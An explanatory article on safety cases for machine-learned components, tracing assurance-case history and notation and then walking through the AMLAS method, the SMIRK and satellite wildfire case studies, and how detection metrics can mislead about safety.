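# Safety cases for machine learning components in larger systems

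## What is a safety case, and what changes when a component is learned from data?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, and in many industries a regulator examines it before the system may operate. Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people, such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Engineers now also write them for systems that contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. One example is a camera-based sign detector in a car. Another is a risk predictor in a clinic, which estimates from a patient's record how likely the patient is to become seriously ill, so that staff can decide whom to see first.

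A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a form of argument that can be applied to any property. A security case, for example, argues that a system resists attack, and *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to fairness, accountability and sustainability. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines assurance cases for any system, service or organisation that has to work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Whatever the property, the argument holds only for the stated application and environment, so a case for a car on paved roads does not cover the same car on a farm track.

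### From checklists to arguments

Older British safety law often prescribed exactly what employers had to do. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives the example of the 1965 power press regulations, under which nobody could use a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule instead specifies the result and lets the employer choose how to achieve it. For example, the Factories Act 1961 required secure fencing around every dangerous part of machinery, without listing the parts or describing the fence.

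Detailed rules can work, but somebody has to know about a danger before writing a rule against it. Many people credited the press regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson suspects that active inspectors also helped. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes about two hundred years of British rules that followed events and struggled to keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set a general goal of safety and left the method to those responsible. Operators who choose their own method must show why it is good enough, and the safety case developed out of that obligation.

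The nuclear industry was the first to require safety cases. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 a plant needs a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. The offshore industry followed much later, after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that the operator of every installation should submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Railways and military systems also require explicit safety cases, according to *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield).

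In all these regimes the operator writes the case. Wilkinson's reasons are that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse it. This differs from self-regulation because the regulator challenges the analysis and can forbid the activity. Once the regulator has accepted the case, the operator commits an offence by departing from it.

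### Hazard, residual risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Examples are a moving belt within reach of a worker's hand, a car that enters a junction at speed past a stop sign, and a seriously ill patient whom nobody plans to examine. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Engineers reduce it with controls such as guards, alarms, procedures and training, and the risk that remains is called residual risk.

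Residual risk is rarely zero, so a safety case needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The British standard is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Wilkinson calls demonstrating this the main requirement of every safety case regime. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, the courts have required employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

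Wilkinson describes how this worked on one offshore gas platform, where the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block. According to a numerical risk assessment, the risk did not warrant any changes, but experienced engineers disagreed. Moving the pipe or building a separate accommodation platform would have cost too much to be reasonably practicable, but the operator strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted a system that releases the gas pressure automatically. Wilkinson also complains more broadly that such assessments often go beyond their data. For instance, failure rates for ordinary valves are well documented, but they may not hold for the very large, individually made shut-down valves on a platform. The same concern applies to any learned component that is tested on one population and used on another.

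### How the argument is laid out

Early safety cases were mostly long prose, and reviewers had to extract the argument themselves. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), created at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows the argument as a diagram with six main kinds of element. A safety case for a conveyor belt in a packing hall, with an emergency stop button at each work station, can illustrate them. The hazard is that the moving belt could drag a worker's hand into the rollers.

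| Element | Statement | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The emergency stop adequately controls the hazard. | (top of the argument) |
| Context C1 | Packing hall with three work stations; belt speed up to 0.5 metres per second; load up to 200 kilograms | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argue over each way in which the stop could fail | G1 |
| Assumption A1 | The hazard analysis has found every credible way in which the stop could fail. | S1 |
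| Justification J1 | The machinery standard for this plant accepts an argument by type of failure. | S1 |
| Goal G2 | A worker at any station can reach a stop button. | S1 |
| Goal G3 | No single electrical failure prevents the stop from working. | S1 |
| Goal G4 | The belt comes to rest within half a second of a button press. | S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Survey of the work stations | G2 |
| Solution Sn2 | Circuit analysis report | G3 |
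| Solution Sn3 | Records of stopping tests at full speed and full load | G4 |

A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false. A strategy explains how the goals beneath a goal support it. Context sets the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, while a justification explains why the author finds a goal or strategy acceptable. A solution is only a reference to a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they attach, but a justification applies only to its own element. The notation does not allow loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

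G2, G3 and G4 together do not establish G1, although they are offered as sufficient. Nothing in the table shows that half a second is soon enough to save a hand, and at full speed the belt could travel up to 25 centimetres in that time. A careful reviewer would ask for another goal, with evidence about the distance between the work stations and the rollers. The diagram looks just as tidy without that goal, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. The notation does, however, let a reader see where to object.

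The international standard on assurance, which Stroud quotes, defines an argument as valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The conveyor argument is not yet valid because it is missing a goal. With that goal added, it could still be unsound, for example if A1 is false because the hazard analysis overlooked a way for the stop to fail.

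The main alternative to GSN is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), a notation from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence as a reference to a supporting document. These correspond to GSN's goal, strategy and solution. Writers of a safety case may omit the argument where the reasoning is obvious, and they can include context in the claim itself. A case in one notation is fairly easy to translate into the other.

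### A component and the system it serves

The stop button is a component, and whether its failure is dangerous depends on the conveyor, the hall and the people who work there. If the belt ran behind a fence that nobody could pass, a broken button would endanger no one. The same is true of learned components, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their paper presents AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for such components, with a road sign detector as the worked example.

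In that example a camera sends images to the detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label. The results go into a database that tracks objects over time and combines them with information from other channels. A decision component then works the brakes, accelerator and steering. The detector can go wrong in several ways, and each leads to a different danger:

- If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed.
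- If it takes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may brake without reason, and the driver behind may run into it.
- If it reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, a car on a motorway may stop on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

The likelihood and severity of each of these depend on the roads, the traffic and the rest of the vehicle. Paterson and colleagues therefore distinguish safety claims from claims about performance or reliability. A safety claim makes sense only with reference to the system around the component, its role in that system, the environment and the hazards present.

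The clinic's risk predictor cannot injure anyone directly either, and any harm depends on how staff use its scores. If it gives a very ill patient a low score, the mistake may do little harm when a nurse examines every patient regardless, but the patient may die if the score alone decides who waits. Too many high scores are also dangerous, because staff then spend time on healthy patients instead of ill ones. Paterson and colleagues describe a similar balance in systems that detect disease in medical scans, where developers must decide what mix of missed cases and false alarms is sufficiently safe.

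This affects the order of work. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, recommends considering the entire system before focusing hazard analysis on the AI component. It also affects what the component's developers have to assume. Adelard notes elsewhere that an explicit assumption in GSN can mark a matter that another party has to settle. For instance, the detector team assumes that the vehicle team has correctly worked out what the car needs from the detector, and it cannot correct a mistake in those requirements by building the detector well.

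### What a learned component takes away

The conveyor argument relies on three assumptions so ordinary that nobody would write them into the diagram. Engineers can specify in advance exactly what the stop circuit must do. They can inspect the circuit, or the program that controls it, piece by piece. If a test reveals a fault, they will fix it before the machine goes into service.

The first change is that developers can no longer write a complete specification. For a sign detector, they can still state a general requirement, such as "detect stop signs", but not the detailed rules for meeting it. A single high-definition video frame consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and no one knows how to write down which combinations of them show a stop sign. So the developers collect examples. In supervised learning, the most common approach for such tasks, each example pairs an input *x* with a correct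 output *y*. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* links the two, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and use a training procedure to search for a function *h* that approximates *f*. The procedure adjusts the parameters of *h*, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the "loss", a measure of how far the outputs of *h* are from the correct ones. The developers also need *h* to work on inputs outside the training data, which a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee.

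Paterson and colleagues write that machine learning replaces detailed specifications "with representative data sets", so a gap in the data is a gap in the specification. If the training images contain hardly any signs half hidden by branches, the developers have barely specified how the detector should handle them. Errors in the data matter just as much. If the clinic's records list a patient as healthy because a doctor missed the diagnosis, the risk predictor learns that mistake as a correct answer, and a test against the same records will count it as a success.

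Learning a component from data also makes line-by-line review less useful. A reviewer of ordinary software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and check what each line is for. The program that runs a neural network can be inspected the same way, but it is short and general, and much the same program could run a sign detector or a disease detector. The two detectors differ in their parameters, often millions of them, and a reviewer cannot normally match any one parameter to a requirement. Earlier research for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) described the biases of such systems as unclear and their malfunctions as "mysterious". Adelard concludes that hazard analysis for the safety case becomes very difficult without a specification of expected behaviour or a visible decision process.

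Testing alone cannot fill this gap. On the conveyor, a test at full load also covers lighter loads, because engineers understand the physics of the brake and know which condition is worst. They have no comparable theory of a sign detector. A detector that recognises a sign in fog and in low sun may still miss it when the two occur together. Testers cannot try every scene either, because the range of scenes on a public road has no practical limit.

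Finally, developers can no longer promise to remove every fault they know about. A programmer who finds a dangerous bug in ordinary software can usually change the lines responsible, but a learned component has no such lines. Its developers can add examples of the failure and train the model again, which may fix all or part of the problem, or cause errors in cases the component used to get right. Some errors always remain, and the requirements have to allow for them. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A car at a steady 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in just under six seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes roughly 170 frames. The detector may miss the sign in eight or nine of them. The car can tolerate these misses because the decision component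 has many chances to notice each sign.

Unlike the developer of the stop circuit, the developer of a learned component therefore has to argue that the remaining errors are rare enough, and of such a kind, that the rest of the system keeps the risk acceptable. ALARP still applies to these errors. If more training data or a second sensor would reduce the misses at a reasonable cost, the developer must add them even if the error rate is already low.

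All of this assumes that the component stops learning before it goes into use. Some systems continue to learn during operation. A safety case for such a system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases, and its report deals mainly with components that learn once and then stay fixed.

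## How is the argument for a learned component built, from hazard to evidence?

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, builds this argument in six stages, which run alongside data collection, model training and testing. Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims and evidence with blanks for the details of a particular system. The first pattern opens with the claim "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The developers of a sign detector replace the words in brackets with its name and attach their own documents wherever the pattern requires context or evidence. The completed patterns link together to form a safety case for the component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole vehicle.

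| Stage | Main claim | Evidence | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment. | The arguments from the later stages | The vehicle team has identified the right requirements. |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model preserve the intent of the component's safety requirements. | Expert review or simulation | The chosen metrics and conditions reflect what matters on the road. |
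| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and check the model. | A justification of the data requirements, and checks of the data against them | The team knows which features of the environment affect the model. |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way, and it passes their own tests. | Development log and internal test results | The internal test data resemble what the model will meet later. |
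| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development. | Independent tests and, where feasible, mathematical proof | The verification data represent real use, including its hard cases. |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. | Hardware checks, integration tests and arrangements for monitoring in use | Somebody will notice if the recorded conditions of use change. |

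Only the first entry in the last column appears as an explicit assumption in the published patterns. The others are implicit in the way each pattern supports its claim, so a reviewer has to look for them. Developers return to earlier stages when a later one gives poor results. For example, if the detector fails in fog at the fifth stage, they may have to revise the requirements, collect more foggy images and retrain the model.

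### From a missed sign to three requirements

Paterson and colleagues carry their stop-sign example through all six stages, as an illustration without measured results. The example begins with the hazard from a missed stop sign. The vehicle team first decides how many missed signs would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The team then divides that number by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance. If the limit were one missed sign and the car passed 200 signs, it could miss no more than one sign in 200.

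From the frame rate and the way the decision component combines detections, the team then works out in how many frames the detector has to find each sign. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road determine how far away the detector must start to find the sign. Similar analyses of false and misplaced signs lead to two more requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.
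- **SR2:** The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements would apply equally to a detector with hand-written rules, because none of them refers to machine learning. They depend heavily on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met SR2 could report a nonexistent stop sign about once every three seconds, so the decision component must ignore signs that appear only briefly. Paterson and colleagues list the factors behind the three figures but do not show the calculation. A real safety case would have to include it, because every later stage relies on SR1, SR2 and SR3 being correct.

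### Requirements for the model

SR3 is in metres, but an object detector draws boxes on an image. The second stage therefore translates the safety requirements into measures that developers can calculate from the model's output. The usual measure of how well a box fits is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the predicted box and the true box overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

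Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real signs that the model finds. Mean average precision (mAP) combines these into a single number between 0 and 1 by averaging precision over levels of recall, and then over the types of object.

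The first requirement for the model, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes all lower this score, so it relates to SR1, SR2 and SR3, but a detector can reach 0.90 and still violate SR1. The second, MLR2, covers robustness and requires the model to meet MLR1 as conditions vary within stated ranges. Rain and fog each range from none to high, glare comes from several angles, and ambient light may be normal, bright or dark. Objects may block up to half of the sign, and the sign may have minor or severe damage.

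Paterson and colleagues suggest checking that a model which meets these requirements will also meet the original ones, either by having experts review the translation or by simulating a car whose detector performs exactly as MLR1 and MLR2 require and seeing whether it stops where it should. For position, the paper proposes to calculate real distances from the video and show that a box poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. But the safety case needs the converse, that any box which violates SR3 also counts against MLR1. Otherwise a model could pass while placing signs more than 1.2 metres from where they stand.

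### Data in place of a specification

Because the training data serve as a detailed specification, the third stage sets requirements for the data themselves, which AMLAS groups under four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement in the example | How the developers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble what the component will meet in use. | DR1: The images are representative of those from the car's camera. DR2: All signs are ones found on UK roads. | The camera differs from the car's but has comparable performance and the same resolution. The images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that do not apply in the UK. |
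| Accuracy | Measurements and labels are correct. | DR3: Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it. | Trained staff draw the boxes, and the team checks a random sample. |
| Balance | Each type of object has enough examples. | DR4: Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of examples. | The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed-limit signs. |
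| Completeness | The data cover the range of conditions. | DR5: The data include each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2. | Too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. |

At this stage of the argument, the developers must show that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and that the data meet them. A reviewer could question both claims. Removing German signs from the images does not add any British signs that are missing, and it leaves other differences between the two countries' roads. For example, DR2 covers only which signs appear, not where they stand, which is usually on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain.

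DR5 is also demanding, because the levels that Paterson and colleagues list for rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage allow 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign. DR5 covers only "viable" combinations, so developers can leave out impossible ones, but many of the rest will be rare on real roads. Developers can fill the gaps in the data with synthetic images if they can show that artificial rain affects the model in much the same way as real rain.

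The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on development data and compare finished candidates on internal test data. A separate team controls the third set, the verification data, which the developers do not see until they consider a model ready for release.

### Choosing a model and trying to break it

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. In the fourth stage of the example, the developers choose YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used type of object detector. To save time, they start from the parameters of a system for an autonomous truck, reasoning that a truck's camera captures much the same things as a car's. They record each such decision and the reasons for it in a development log.

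Several candidates pass the internal tests. The developers compare how often each one misses a sign and how often it reports a false one, and keep only the models that no other candidate beats on both counts. To choose among these, they have to judge how much harm a miss in one frame does compared with a false detection, which depends on the car. The log is useful evidence because a reviewer can see from it how the developers made such decisions, but the reviewer still has to judge whether their reasons were good.

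When developers pick the best of many models by its score on one set of images, they partly fit their choice to those images, and some of the winner's lead may be luck. Test data can also leak into training less obviously, for instance when nearly identical frames from one video end up in both sets. The fifth stage therefore requires verification data that played no part in development.

The verification data should also be deliberately hard, so the people who collect them look for realistic situations where the detector is likely to fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Unlike the development data, this set does not have to be balanced or complete. The score on it does not estimate how often the detector will fail on an ordinary journey, because difficult scenes are far more common in the test than on the road.

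Fog is a particular problem for the camera in the example, and the detector is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. The testers use DeepCert, a method that represents fog as a change to the image with strength ε (epsilon). They increase ε until the model no longer meets MLR1. In the paper's illustrative graph, this happens at 0.5, so if normal fog stays below that level, the team can argue that the model is robust to it. DeepCert can also prove mathematically that no simulated fog below a given ε will make the model misclassify a particular image.

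Such a proof is stronger than a test, but it covers only the images in the verification set and the mathematical model of fog. The team would need separate evidence that real fog behaves like the model, and more measurements for the comparison with human drivers. These proofs also take a lot of computing, and Paterson and colleagues write that the methods cannot yet handle the large networks in many industrial products. Tests therefore supply most of the evidence for most components.

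### Fitting the model into the car

A model that passes its tests on the developers' computers may perform worse in the car. In the example, the car's small computer needs a compressed version of the model, which stores the parameters with less numerical precision. This can change the model's output, so the sixth stage requires the team to repeat the verification on the car's hardware and show that the compressed model still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

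The team also keeps a log of all its assumptions about deployment, including the sensors, the computer, the software libraries and the kinds of scene the detector will process. If any of these differs from what the developers expected, the team has to show that the difference does no harm. The last part of the argument covers how people will detect and handle violations of these assumptions once the car is on the road.

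### SMIRK: a complete case in simulation

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) carried out all six AMLAS stages for a working component and published the software, the data and the whole safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. The team came from Swedish research institutes and companies. None of them had helped create AMLAS, although its developers gave them a workshop.

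The operating conditions are very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, but the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, and the driver can do almost nothing about that.

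SMIRK first uses radar to detect an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a version of YOLO checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then looks for signs that the image is unlike the training data. Its main part is a second neural network that compresses and reconstructs each image. This network reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike those in the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes this check.

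Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the verification tests on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians in these images were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

| Measure | Written limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
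| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row looks low beside the second because the total includes images with no pedestrian in them.)

By Borg and colleagues' own figures, SMIRK did not meet the requirement in the last row, although they conclude that it met them all. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences. With the safety cage in place, the rate was 2.3%, and the complete component passed only because the results use a limit of 3%.

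The cage also reduced one hazard while increasing the other. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. All of those pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of the images (92%) showed the construction worker. This is probably because the worker's clothing looked unlike anything in the training data, which contained only people in casual or business clothes. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently, so even one such error could prevent the car from braking. However, SMIRK did brake in the four main system tests with the construction worker.

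Those system tests ran the whole car through 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. The team chose them from 2,754 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian as soon as the radar gave its warning and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres a second and had barely slowed when it struck. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before the impact.

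Both collisions count as passes because SMIRK is only required to start braking when a collision is imminent. No requirement limits how many pedestrians the car may hit, or at what speed. Paterson and colleagues derive the detector's requirements from an acceptable number of missed signs, but the SMIRK team took its 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other figures from earlier research. The team checked that these figures were workable in the simulator, which does not establish that they are safe enough.

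The simulator contained only what somebody had programmed, so the model saw very few objects that were not pedestrians, whereas a real road would have many bins, animals and shadows. Team members also struggled with the meaning of "false positive", because a box around a real pedestrian counts as false if its IoU is below 0.5, even though braking for that person would be right. AMLAS required 34 separate documents and other items of evidence, even for such a simple road. Some companies worried about liability and did not want their names attached to particular parts of the work, which makes it harder for a reader to see who did what. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

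### A wildfire detector for satellites

The second complete case comes partly from the developers of AMLAS. For *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) worked with a space company on a neural network for a group of eight small satellites. The satellites cannot send all their images to the ground quickly, so the network would run on board, look for fires in the images and send a short text alert with the location of each one.

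This service also poses two hazards. It may miss a fire, or it may send firefighters to a fire that does not exist while a real one burns elsewhere. The team required the system to find 95% of active fires, to place each within 200 metres of its true location, and to raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. The detection rate and false alarm limit match the performance of FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service. For the network, the team set the maximum location error at six pixels, or 180 metres.

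The developers trained the model on satellite images of South America and first tested it on 1,000 image tiles from the same collection. It missed fires in eight tiles and raised no false alarms. People from another organisation then gathered verification images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies, to cover different types of land. The model failed on every urban image, producing many false detections, although urban land was within the stated scope.

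The developers had already noted that the automatic labels in their data might mark hot surfaces in cities as fires. This may be why the model failed there, and a test on data with the same labels could not have revealed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this limit on its use. The model failed on one other image, where it put a fire in the wrong place, and they had not yet found out why.

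The satellites had not flown with the component, so the deployment stage consisted of a simulation with the intended hardware and real images of Oregon. The team had planned to compare the alerts with those from FIRMS, but the two sets of observations came from different times of day. Instead, people inspected the images by eye. Some cases were ambiguous, so they counted the errors in three ways:

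| Reading of ambiguous cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Strict | 7 | 96 |

The detector found more than 95% of the fires on any of these readings. Hawkins and colleagues write that the strict count of false alarms "marginally missed" the limit of 52 a month, but it was nearly twice the limit. The limit was also generous, because FIRMS raises about 52 false alarms a month across the entire United States, whereas the simulation covered only Oregon. A better conclusion would be that nobody yet knows whether the component meets this requirement, because the answer depends on how a person interprets a patch of blue pixels.

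### More recent cases

SMIRK and the wildfire detector are early demonstrations, and neither was in real use when its safety case appeared. Later projects, including some in railways, have moved closer to real products. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report lessons from Siemens's work on a driverless regional train, which needs a learned component to detect obstacles on the track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) also uses a driverless regional train, but it uses a different form of argument, in which developers start from a list of known weaknesses of AI and try to show that each one is absent, so the case depends on the list being complete.

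Other work concentrates on part of the argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) strengthens the evidence at three points in an existing safety argument for object detection in automated valet parking. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announces a conference talk on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS.

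The application closest to everyday use is in medicine. Paterson and colleagues report that a team has applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer and is in clinical trials and clinical use. It could supply evidence from real operation, which both SMIRK and the wildfire detector lack.

### What AMLAS leaves to others

AMLAS covers only the component and takes its requirements as given. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with guidance on the whole system, such as ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. The SMIRK team did this and found the two processes compatible. Paterson and colleagues also leave open some questions within AMLAS, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

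The method is also mainly for supervised learning that finishes before deployment. It does not directly fit reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error from rewards for its actions. One team has nevertheless applied it to a reinforcement learning component that advises on sepsis treatment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such components. Its example is a small delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before running out of energy, without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones.

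The vehicle's own actions determine what it encounters next, so developers cannot collect a fixed set of correct examples in advance. Imrie and colleagues replace the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties then apply mostly to the simulator in which the vehicle learns. For example, accuracy means the simulator reproduces how the real vehicle moves, and completeness means it covers the places where the vehicle will operate. The safety requirements also have to change to describe whole journeys, because a single turn of the wheels is rarely safe or unsafe in itself.

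### Contracts and templates

Developers can also organise the argument around contracts, as Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed in 2017. In this approach, a component guarantees safety properties as long as stated assumptions hold. For the sign detector, a contract might guarantee SR1 provided that the car stays below a given speed and the camera lens is clean. The vehicle team would have to show that the car keeps to those conditions. It could then rely on the guarantee without examining every detail of how the developers trained the model, and each team could check its own part separately. AMLAS gives much more detail about the work behind the guarantee, so a developer could use its six stages to support a contract.

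In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues published Adelard's argument templates for autonomous systems that contain learned components. The templates concentrate on the requirements for the component and on a system design that includes a safety monitor, a separate mechanism that watches for trouble and can trigger a safe response. Paterson and colleagues object that the templates do not explain how to connect the argument to the daily work of developing a model, which is the main purpose of their own method, AMLAS. They have an interest in the comparison, but the difference is real. A team still deciding how to protect the car from a faulty detector may get more help from the templates, while a team that already has its requirements and needs to build the detector will find more guidance in AMLAS.

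## Why does a good score on one metric not show that a component is safe?

Adelard's templates include an example claim that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that the templates do not explain how the detector's figure affects the crash rate. A better detector should mean fewer crashes, but the templates give no way to work out whether 87%, or even 99%, is enough. A component with a high score may still be unsafe for several reasons.

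### What average precision measures

MLR1 requires the sign detector to reach a mean average precision of 0.90. An object detector attaches a confidence score to every box it draws, and the car ignores boxes below a threshold that the developers choose. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it usually also lets in more false detections, which lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it:

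AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Here P(R) is the precision at recall R. For stop signs alone, AP and mean average precision are equal.

A detector might find 90% of stop signs with no false detections but miss the other 10% at every threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as 0 beyond that, so its AP is 0.90 and it passes MLR1. But it fails SR1, which requires detection in 95% of frames, because it can never exceed 90%.

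The result also depends on the formula. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, list simplified versions of it that various benchmarks use. One version averages the precision at eleven levels of recall from 0 to 1. The same detector has perfect precision at ten of these levels, so it scores 10/11, or about 0.91.

Similarly, high precision does not show that a detector meets SR2, which limits false alarms per frame. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it depends on how common signs are in the test. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the frames without one. If half of the test frames contain a sign, its precision is about 99%. If only one frame in 1,000 contains one, which is closer to ordinary driving, its precision is about 9%.

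Because MLR1 covers all three safety requirements with one score, a strong result on one requirement can make up for a weak result on another. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance. More direct requirements would specify the false alarms per frame, the position error in metres and the recall at the threshold the car will use.

### Errors that fall together

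Even the right metric can mislead if it is an average. Suppose the decision component accepts a stop sign once it has three detections in 20 frames, and the detector is correct in 95% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability that the car misses a sign altogether is the probability of two detections or fewer:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1 and 2

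C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 20. The total is less than 1 in 10²⁰, so the car would practically never miss a sign. But if the misses all fall on the same 5% of signs, the detector still scores 95%, and the car drives past one stop sign in 20.

Even much less clustering would be dangerous. If the detector never recognises 1% of signs and finds the rest in 96% of frames, its overall score is still 95%, but the car misses one sign in 100, twice the illustrative limit of one in 200 from the AMLAS example. SR1 rules this out if we read it as requiring the detector to find each sign in 95% of that sign's frames, but not if testers can pool the frames from all signs.

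Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does a similar calculation for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The system examines 12 images and needs at least six detections to confirm a sign. The safety target is at most two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Assuming errors are independent, Pai calculates that the detector can miss the sign in no more than 10% of images to meet that target.

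| System | Detections needed | Share of images missed | Signs missed if errors are independent | Signs missed if errors fall on the same signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 of 20 | 5% | Fewer than 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 20 |
| Runway alert | 6 of 12 | 10% | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |

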